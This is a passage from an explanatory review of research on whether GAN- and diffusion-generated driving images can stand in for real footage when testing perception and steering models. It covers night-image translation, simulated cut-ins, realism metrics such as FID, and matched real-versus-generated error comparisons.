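This evidence is useful because the error also occurs on a real image, so an engineer who first saw it on a generated image would know to check trucks in real night footage. But Xu and colleagues don't report how often it occurs in either set. A pair of example images could look just as convincing if the detector made this mistake on 10% of real trucks and 60% of generated ones.

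They conclude that their results are inconclusive on whether GAN images alone can validate a perception model quantitatively.

### Clearer gains from training

The generated images were more clearly useful for training. When Xu and colleagues added 3,511 of them to the daytime training set, the detector's mAP on real night images rose from 0.205 to 0.445. Part of that gain came from the number of images, since mAP was 0.343 with 150 generated night images and 0.379 with 150 real ones.

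The generated images also filled a gap in the real night data. In their supplement, Xu and colleagues count 58 motorbikes in the daytime training images and none in the real night training images. They show a real night image in which the detector found a motorbike only after training with generated images.

Xu and colleagues then changed CycleGAN's cycle penalty so that errors on vehicles counted ten times as much as errors on the background. Detectors trained on the resulting images scored 0.455, up from 0.445. This gain is small, given that results in the 150-image comparison varied by about 0.03 between training runs.

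A later training comparison also favours real night images. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a model trained on clear images and real night images scored 24.50 on real night scenes, compared with 21.34 when the night images were generated.

As with generated pedestrians, a gain from training doesn't settle whether the images make good tests.

### GANipulator and sharp cut-ins

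Xu and colleagues wanted to use GANs in place of a graphics simulator. They proposed GANipulator, a set of tools for inserting and deleting objects in a scene and changing its weather or light. In one illustration, they add a child playing in the middle of the road.

They tried part of this idea on sharp cut-ins, in which another vehicle abruptly moves into the lane just ahead. Their footage contained only 11, and they kept all of these for testing. They generated training examples as follows:

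1. Two networks labelled the road and vehicles in frames of ordinary driving.
2. The Unity game engine simulated a vehicle cutting in, using a virtual camera matched to the real one.
3. The program added that vehicle's outline to the label maps.
4. pix2pixHD turned the edited maps into realistic frames.

A video classifier trained on 97 generated cut-in clips, along with 94 real and 110 generated clips of normal driving. Its test set was the 11 real cut-ins and 11 real clips of normal driving. One version of the training clips kept the whole generated frame, and the other kept only the generated vehicle, pasted into the real frame.

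| Training clips | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated vehicle pasted into real frames | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Whole frames generated | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of clip, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the classifier learned very little from the pasted vehicles. Xu and colleagues think it relied on differences in colour and edges instead of movement. Real cut-ins have no pasted edges, which would explain why it missed about two thirds of them. In whole generated frames, the vehicle matches its surroundings, and the generated clips of normal driving keep the classifier from using a generated look as a sign of a cut-in.

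The experiment is small and concerns training rather than testing. Xu and colleagues would have had to run a trained classifier on matching real and generated cut-ins to learn whether the generated ones make good tests.

### Matching scores and matching errors

A detector can score the same on real and generated images in every class and still make different errors on them. Suppose that 200 vehicles appear in both a real and a generated version of a scene, and the detector misses 60 (30%) in each. If it misses the same 60, every failure on the generated images also occurs on the real ones. If the two groups of misses are unrelated, only about 18 vehicles (30% of 60) will be missed in both versions, by chance. The generated images would then give the right miss rate but no information about which vehicles the detector will miss in real darkness.

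To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the same places and objects by day and by night. One way to do this is to use a closed road:

1. Park cars, trucks and motorbikes along the road and film them by day from marked positions.
2. Leave everything in place and film from the same positions after dark, on two nights.
3. Translate the daytime images into night.
4. Run the detector on the real and generated night images, and record which vehicles it misses in each.

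The daytime labels work for every version if people also mark which vehicles are visible at night. The second real night is the baseline, because a detector won't make exactly the same errors on two real recordings. If 50 of the detector's 60 misses on the first real night recur on the second, a generator that reproduces 45 of the 60 is nearly as good as another night of filming.

*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) explains that this kind of matching is difficult with ordinary traffic because it requires real scenes that match the generated ones precisely, with labels for details such as each object's position, orientation and colour. The study avoided the problem by testing only occlusion. It cut cars out of real photographs and placed one in front of another, so the amount of overlap was known exactly. Detection results at different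 amounts of overlap ranked in a similar order on these images and on generated ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Some existing datasets provide part of what the night experiment needs. The Alderley dataset, which *Night-to-Day Translation via Illumination Degradation Disentanglement* (2024) uses, covers one route on a sunny day and again on a stormy night. The places match, but the traffic probably doesn't, and the night images also have rain. ACDC contains images of real streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with matching images in normal conditions. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) uses ACDC as a standard for the realism of generated weather, but this doesn't test whether a model makes the same errors on generated images as on real ones.

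### Later comparisons

No published study appears to have run the full experiment with the same vehicles by day and night, using either a GAN or a diffusion model. Several have examined parts of the question.

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested whether generated night images can be used to rank models correctly. They scored 40 segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on generated night streets and on real ones from ACDC. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for GAN images and 0.85 for Stable Diffusion images. Scores on ordinary Cityscapes images correlated less than half as strongly with scores on the real night images. Generated images can therefore help a developer choose a model for night driving. But the real and generated scenes were different, so the study can't show whether any model made the same errors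 on both.

Results on artificial and real images can also agree well on average but poorly for particular conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared segmentation models' results on artificially altered images with their results in real bad conditions. The average scores correlated strongly, and results on artificial snow predicted results on real snow well, but the correlations for fog and brightness were weak.

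Rosenzweig and colleagues regenerated real Cityscapes streets from their label maps, so their real and generated scenes matched, though not at night. The correlation of about 0.7 that they found for people also held for cars, but it was only 0.40 to 0.46 for the score averaged over all classes in each image. They also compared which wrong class the segmentation model chose, such as road or building in place of pavement. On their better set of generated images, these mistakes were fairly similar to those on real images for large classes such as road and building, but not reliably so for every class.

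Detection agreement is a more direct measure of whether errors match. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare real frames with images of the same views from a neural renderer, which learns a 3D scene from photographs. The measure scores the detections on the rendered image as if those on the real image were correct, then does the reverse and averages the two results. A car that the detector misses in both images therefore doesn't lower the score.

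The renderings changed the results considerably, and one detector, FCOS3D, lost more than half its mAP. Agreement was lower when more distant objects were included. Training the detectors further on rendered images raised agreement, but the test then applies to the car only if it uses the retrained detector. Lindström and colleagues left out night and heavy rain because no renderer of driving scenes could yet handle lens flare and spray.

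Detectors still perform worse on diffusion-generated images than on real ones. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, rebuilt real drives in a simulator and used a diffusion model to make the results look real. Three detectors kept between 59% and 69% of their real-image mAP on these images. The best detector also changed, from PETR on the real frames (60.4%, against 53.4% for DETR3D) to DETR3D on the generated ones (37.0%, against 35.5% for PETR). Some of the loss came from vehicles that didn't line up exactly with the originals, so the images' appearance can't explain all of it.

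A model can give matching outputs for a real image and a generated one while relying on different parts of each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, used a program to find small changes to an image that would shift a model's output by a set amount. They mapped the pixels that changed most, which indicate the parts of the image the output depends on, and compared the maps for real images and diffusion-generated counterparts that imitated the look of a simulator. In 426 of 2,880 cases (15%), the generated image ranked well on appearance and output, but its map differed markedly from the real image's. A steering model might, for example, use the lane edges in one image and the sky in the other. The 15% is only a rough indication, because it depends on how they ranked the cases and a second way of making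 the maps often gave different results.

The comparison can also include the car's actions. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) describes road tests in which a real car approached either a real obstacle or a virtual copy added to its camera image, with the same starting position, planned path and obstacle position. The car stopped without a collision in both cases. This is encouraging, but testing whether failures match would also require obstacles that the car fails to stop for.

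In the closest experiment on darkness, Pais and colleagues darkened photographs of people and compared detection scores with those for people photographed in real darkness. The real images had shown almost no effect of darkness, but fewer than 100 of the people in them were in very dim light, so the researchers used darkened images to examine that range in a separate test. On these images, mAP fell from about 30% to 10% or less as the light dropped to a hundredth of its starting level. The researchers kept the camera's sensitivity fixed, but a car's camera could raise it at night, so the drop still needs to be confirmed on real images taken with a car's camera settings.

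## How much realism a test image needs

A driving model often makes fewer errors on simulator images after an image translator makes them look more like photographs. The translator may have removed false alarms caused by the images' artificial look, or it may have hidden real faults in the driving model. It is hard to tell which, partly because researchers use "realism" to mean several different things.

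### Making simulator images look like training images

Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, tested whether translation makes simulator images worse at revealing faults. They compared three translators:

- CycleGAN, trained on unpaired simulator images and target images.
- Neural style transfer, which adjusts a simulator image step by step until its texture matches that of a chosen target image.
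- SAEVAE, their own design, which uses two autoencoders instead of a GAN.

In SAEVAE, an autoencoder V learns to reconstruct the target images and then stays fixed. Another autoencoder, S, learns to redraw each simulator image x by lowering this loss:

L = ‖S(x) − x‖₁ + α‖V(S(x)) − S(x)‖₁

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The left-hand term keeps the new image close to the original. The right-hand term is low if V can reconstruct the new image well, which suggests that the image resembles the target images. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

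Amini and Nejati tested the steering models Autumn, Chauffeur, Dave-2 and Epoch, along with the object detector YOLOv5. They trained the steering models on the Udacity Jungle dataset and tested them on images from the simulator BeamNG. They trained YOLOv5 on KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car, and tested it on Virtual KITTI, a computer-rendered counterpart. They acknowledge that Udacity Jungle isn't real footage, so the steering results show the effect of making test images resemble a model's training images, not real roads.

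The bottom row of the table gives results on unused images from the same source as the training images. A good translator should bring the scores close to those results.

| Test images | Mean steering error | Detection score for cars (mAP) | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator images, no translation | 0.522 | 0.0065 | 1.9 seconds |
| SAEVAE | 0.364 | 0.0079 | 2.1 seconds |
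| CycleGAN | 0.469 | 0.0038 | 2.7 seconds |
| Neural style transfer | 0.522 | 0.0054 | 19.4 seconds |
| Same source as the training images | 0.245 | 0.0143 | not applicable |

SAEVAE closed 57% of the gap in steering error, compared with 19% for CycleGAN. The detection results deserve little weight because YOLOv5 detected almost nothing, scoring below 0.02 even on real photographs.

Amini and Nejati also let the steering models drive on 100 random roads in BeamNG and counted how often at least half of the car left the lane. With SAEVAE, the average count fell by 24% to 40%, depending on the model, though the change for Epoch was not statistically significant. The paper's summary gives a reduction in failures of up to 80%, but that figure matches the improvement in how close Autumn kept to the middle of the lane, not a drop in lane departures.

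### Whether the translated images found more faults

To estimate how many faults the images could reveal, Amini and Nejati clustered each model's internal activations on the test images and counted the clusters. They assumed that failures in the same cluster probably have the same cause. For the steering models, the untranslated images formed between 2 and 15 clusters, the SAEVAE images between 50 and 104, and the CycleGAN images between 80 and 98. Style transfer left the count at 2 for three of the models and reduced it from 15 to 5 for Epoch.

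Amini and Nejati conclude that translation preserves the ability to find faults and often improves it. But the cluster count, as they describe it, covers all the test images, including those the model got right, so even a faultless model would have clusters. The count may have risen because the networks responded to all the raw BeamNG images in much the same way and could tell one bend from another only after translation. That would make the translated images better tests, but it doesn't mean that the models have 104 faults.

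One measure of the images' diversity, the volume that their features span, did not change. Another, based on the features' standard deviations, fell by 11% to 33% for the steering images and by 3% to 16% for the detection images.

For some networks, translation also reduced the share of unfamiliar images. With CycleGAN, this share fell by 96 percentage points for Dave-2 and 69 for Epoch. Amini and Nejati treat these falls as a loss of test coverage, but translation is supposed to make images more familiar by making them resemble the training set.

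Their strongest evidence for translation comes from the correlation between steering errors on single images and departures from the lane. Across the 100 roads, SAEVAE raised this correlation by 1.32 for Chauffeur. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so it was at most −0.32 before translation and at least 0.32 afterwards. On the raw images, then, roads with larger steering errors tended to have fewer departures, the opposite of what you would expect from a useful test. The correlation also rose for Autumn and Epoch but fell by 0.10 for Dave-2.

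An independent inspector judged all the translated images valid, but the standard was lenient. An image failed only if its road or vehicles were missing or too malformed to recognise, so a road that bent the wrong way would have passed.

Amini and Nejati call the extra errors on untranslated images "erroneous" and so treat them as false alarms. They had no real roads matching the ones in BeamNG, so they could not check which departures would have happened on a real road.

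### Four meanings of realism

When researchers call a generated road image realistic, they may mean any of these:

- Visual realism: people think the image looks like a photograph.
- Statistical similarity: a set of generated images has the same overall statistics as a set of real ones.
- Preserved content: the road, vehicles and people are still where they were in the source image.
- Matching response: the model under test gives the same output as it would on a real image of the same scene.

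Testers need a matching response to trust a failure, but measuring it requires a real image of the same scene. They seldom have one, so they use the other three as substitutes.

The usual measure of statistical similarity is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Inception, a network trained to classify everyday pictures, converts each image into a list of features. The program then calculates the features' mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. It does this for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g), and compares the results:

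FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. For example, if the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike.

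FID does not depend on which source image each generated image came from. Suppose a translator turned every left-hand bend into a convincing right-hand bend, and vice versa. If the set contained equal numbers of each, the FID could be close to zero even though every expected steering angle was wrong. *HanoiWorld* (2026), a paper on models that predict driving scenes, also warns that FID may miss physical plausibility and what matters for planning a route.

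Checking that a translation preserved the content requires comparing each translated image with its source. One method runs a segmentation model on both and measures how much the label maps differ. This would catch the reversed bends, because the pixels labelled "road" would be in different places.

Different measures can accept very different images. Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2023), in *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI*, used a diffusion model to replace the main object in photographs, such as a dog with a panda. Of the images based on one photograph collection, 92% passed their FID threshold, but only 49% passed on structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the new image with those of the original. Structural similarity penalises any large change, including deliberate ones. On a collection of low-resolution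 images, FID was stricter, accepting 8% against 29% for structural similarity.

### Which measures follow the model's errors

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, had what Amini and Nejati lacked for steering, which was a real image to match each simulator image. They used two tasks:

- For vehicle detection, they ran the detector YOLOv3 on 1,064 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI.
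- For lane keeping, they ran Dave-2 on 197 pairs from a model car, one sixteenth of full size, on an 11-metre indoor track. They matched these pairs by hand.

For each task, they trained CycleGAN and pix2pix, a predecessor of pix2pixHD, and saved a copy of each about 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through training. This gave six translators per task, from poor to good. They then checked whether 13 existing quality measures rose and fell with the model's errors, using the model's results on the real images as the baseline.

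The table shows how some of these measures, and two new ones, correlate with prediction error. Every measure is a kind of distance, so a useful one should correlate positively. FID and the related kernel inception distance have one figure per task because they score whole sets of images. The others have a range because Lambertenghi and Stocco calculated a separate correlation for each translator.

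| Measure | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet inception distance | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Kernel inception distance | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average squared difference between pixels | −0.35 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.45 |
| Segmentation difference, general-purpose model | −0.02 to 0.23 | −0.10 to 0.25 |
| Segmentation difference, model tuned to the task, all relevant classes | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
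| Segmentation difference, model tuned to the task, only vehicles or only road | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

Only the measure in the bottom row correlated positively with the model's errors for every translator in both tasks, and the correlation was always at least 0.15. It compares only the class that matters most, which is vehicles for the detector and road for the steering model. Including the other relevant classes made the measure worse, presumably because a change in the sky or the trees seldom affects the model's output.

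For the three pix2pix translators, images closer to the real photograph pixel by pixel had larger detection errors. This is probably because vehicles fill a small part of the picture, so a translator can get the sky and road almost exactly right and still smear a distant car.

Even the best correlation is too weak to use for approving individual images. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in error, and one of 0.15 for about 2%. For vehicle detection with CycleGAN, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.21 and then 0.15 as training progressed. The measure seems to detect badly broken images more reliably than the subtler faults in a good translator's images. The FID figures are uncertain because each is based on the averages of only a handful of translators.

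Lambertenghi and Stocco also measured attention errors, meaning how poorly the image areas that most influenced the model's output overlapped with the vehicles or the road. The vehicles-or-road measure mostly correlated negatively with these errors, as low as −0.45 for one lane-keeping translator, so it can't show whether the model is using the right part of the picture.

Lambertenghi and Stocco found that the best-trained CycleGAN was the only translator whose detection errors were statistically indistinguishable from those on real photographs. Amini and Nejati had instead found that CycleGAN lowered the detection score on the same two datasets. Lambertenghi and Stocco's result is more credible because their detector used well-established weights, while Amini and Nejati's barely worked. But it covers the overall spread of errors, and the Volkswagen night test shows that similar totals can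 hide very different errors.

### Recognisable images with the wrong label

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) wanted to find failures that could occur in practice. Their program, SINVAD, therefore changes an image's latent code instead of its pixels, so that the result should still resemble the training data.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, used 220 human assessors to test SINVAD and four other generators of images that classifiers get wrong. Two people looked at each image and said what it showed, if anything. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if people could confidently give it any label from the task. This is looser than the standard for a valid test image, because the expected label may be wrong, so they checked separately whether the image still showed what it had started as.

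In one task, every image started as a house number 5. Two automatic checks accepted all of SINVAD's images. Excluding images on which the two assessors disagreed, 90% were recognisable to people as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The test counted the other 91% as errors because the classifier didn't answer "5", although people didn't see a 5 either. Across all five generators, 38% of the recognisable house numbers kept their label.

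The automatic checks used autoencoders, and one was the method that Stocco and colleagues had used to warn of crashes in a simulator. On average, the checks agreed with people 78% of the time. People could read 61% of the black-and-white house numbers from DeepJanus, but the checks rejected nearly all of them because the training photographs were in colour. On detailed photographs of everyday objects, the checks accepted every image, including some from SINVAD that people considered meaningless.

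Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on a rich set of photographs learns small features, such as edges and textures, from which it can rebuild almost anything. SAEVAE may share this weakness, because street scenes are similarly rich and its loss favors images that an autoencoder can reconstruct.

### What people judge in road images

More recent studies ask people to rate driving images directly. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), five people rated 250 artificial images and 75 real ones without knowing which were which. They scored each image from 1 to 5 for visual realism and, separately, for physical plausibility. On each, 91% of the artificial images had a median score of at least 4. The researchers had already accepted these images, so the figure doesn't measure how often the generator fails.

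In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), people rated simulated lane images 3.89 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 for real ones. They saw each image for three seconds, which is long enough to notice an artificial look, but they had no source image for comparing the position of the lane lines.

*WorldLens* (2025) gives more detailed instructions for rating generated video, covering perspective, flicker, lighting, shadows, textures and the consistency of the scene. But a video could do well on all of these and still show a different road from the one the tester asked for.

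Other studies compare artificial images only with each other. For *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), 22 people looked at two artificially foggy versions of each of 20 photographs and chose the more realistic one. Such a test can rank two fog generators but can't show that either one's output resembles real fog. The study used human judges partly because there is no widely accepted measure of how realistic artificial fog looks.

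Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also judge realism. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), two of them accepted 80% to 84% of road images that a diffusion model had altered to cause errors, against about 97% to 98% of unaltered ones. The study also reports finding the same kinds of mapping failure in ordinary driving, partly in footage from a Tesla-mounted camera. This is better evidence than a realism score because it concerns the failures themselves.

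### Diffusion edits in a running simulator

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues measured realism, checked the road and then let driving models react to the images. They compared three ways of editing a frame from Udacity's simulator:

- Instruction editing changes the whole frame according to a written request, such as "change season to autumn".
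- Inpainting keeps the simulator's road pixels and repaints everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement then makes a light pass over the whole picture, guided by the edges in the original, so that the road and its surroundings match.

The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds to edit each frame, so Baresi and colleagues trained CycleGAN to imitate the edits. CycleGAN took 0.012 seconds per frame. During a drive, the simulator renders a frame, CycleGAN changes its look, and the driving model produces a steering command from the changed frame. The simulator then moves the car according to that command and renders the next frame. Leaving the road or hitting something counts as a failure.

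The program compares the road areas in the original and edited frames to catch edits that widen a road or add a junction. It uses the one-class segmentation measure from Lambertenghi and Stocco's study, which here runs from 0 to 1 (identical), and discards any frame that scores below 0.9. Baresi and colleagues also left out rain and snow because a slippery road could change the correct steering angle.

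In 87 of the pairs they compared, people agreed on whether the edit had changed the road. The program let through 3 of the 23 pairs in which they judged that the road had changed (13%) and discarded 16 of the 64 in which they judged that it had not (25%). The published error rates of 3% and 18% are lower because they are percentages of all 87 pairs.

Baresi and colleagues tested each of four steering models under nine conditions with each editing method. They grouped the conditions by how far the edited images were from the models' training images. The table gives total failures across the four models.

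| Editing method | Diffusion images discarded | Familiar conditions, such as summer | In between, such as autumn | Unfamiliar, such as a dust storm | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The simulator's own weather and lighting produced 31 failures. Instruction editing produced more than two thirds of the 600 failures in the table, but people rated its images less realistic than those from the other two methods. Choosing a method by the number of failures it finds would therefore favor the least realistic images.

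Baresi and colleagues suggest that the odd-looking images may have misled the models even though the road was intact, or that these images may have been further from the training images. In familiar conditions, all three methods were about equally far from the training images, yet instruction editing still caused 35 failures, compared with 12 and 22 for the other two, so distance doesn't seem to explain everything. Instruction editing also changed the road most often, which gave the check more chances to miss a bad frame. False alarms were also common among the worst failures on pasted pedestrians and cars.

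People rated the realism of the diffusion models' pictures, but the driving tests used CycleGAN's imitations of those pictures, which nobody rated.

Preserving content also means that some faults go undetected. Inpainting leaves the simulator's road unchanged, so it can add a dust storm around the road but no dust on it, and it can't reveal a fault that depends on how the road surface looks.

In a further test in the city simulator CARLA, the driving system InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles with the original images. With edited images, it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles. The check in this test covered traffic lights as well as the road, but it compares the area labelled "traffic light", not the colour of the lamp, so a frame would pass even if an edit turned a red lamp grey. Somebody would have to look at the 25 cases to know whether InterFuser ignored a visible red light.

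### Comparing responses directly

Rebuilding artificial scenes in reality shows how closely a model's responses to the two match. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) did this for models that describe the inside of a car. The researchers restaged 53 rendered scenes, some of which the model had passed and some failed, in a real vehicle with three volunteers, a baby doll and objects such as a phone and a cola can. The model's performance on the rendered and real versions agreed in 89% of cases.

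The method worked without photorealistic images and gives testers a number that visual ratings can't. However, the 89% combines passes and failures, so the share of failures that recurred in the real car may be higher or lower. It is also much easier to stage a phone on a car seat than a child in front of a moving car.

A model may rely on different parts of the real and generated images even when its outputs match. Across ten diffusion generators and three models, Safaei and colleagues found that similarity in appearance and similarity in output were each at most weakly and inconsistently related to whether a model relied on the same parts. They also tried adjusting the generators so that models would rely on the same parts, but found no advantage.

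*C-DFF* (2026) makes such differences easier to interpret by sorting them by object class. The program divides the image into a grid and averages the model's reliance over all the cells of each class:

importance of a class = total reliance in its cells / number of its cells

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steering model's total reliance on 120 road cells is 6.0 in the real image and 2.4 in the generated one, so the average per cell falls from 0.05 to 0.02. If the average reliance per sky cell rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the model relies less on the road and more on the sky in the generated image. A tester should then distrust the result even if the steering angle is the same.

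### Fewer false alarms or hidden faults

Amini and Nejati argue that testers should give a network images like the ones it trained on. Otherwise, the test measures the mismatch between the two sets of images along with the network's driving. The nonsensical correlation for Chauffeur on raw BeamNG images supports their argument.

Real roads also contain things that were not in the training images, and those are often what a tester most needs to try. A translator learns from two sets of images and cannot distinguish the simulator's flaws from other differences between the sets. If the simulator images include dusk and all the target photographs show midday, the translator may learn to remove the dusk along with the artificial textures. A model that steers badly at dusk would then pass. The GAN in DESIGNATE tended to erase distant cars, so translation can remove objects as well as change the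 light.

Counting failures isn't enough to determine how realistic a test image needs to be. Suppose a tester has 100 simulator scenes and a real photograph of each, and the model fails on 20 of the photographs.

| Test images | Failures | Also fail on the real photograph | False alarms | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw simulator images | 40 | 18 | 22 | 2 |
| Translated images | 22 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

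Translation removes 12 false alarms but hides 6 real failures. The translated images are better for estimating the failure rate, since their 22% is close to the true 20%. The raw images may be better for finding faults to fix, if the tester is willing to sort out the extra false alarms. Lambertenghi and Stocco's pairs would allow a count like this for real models, but their paper reports the spread of the errors and their correlations, not which images failed in both versions.
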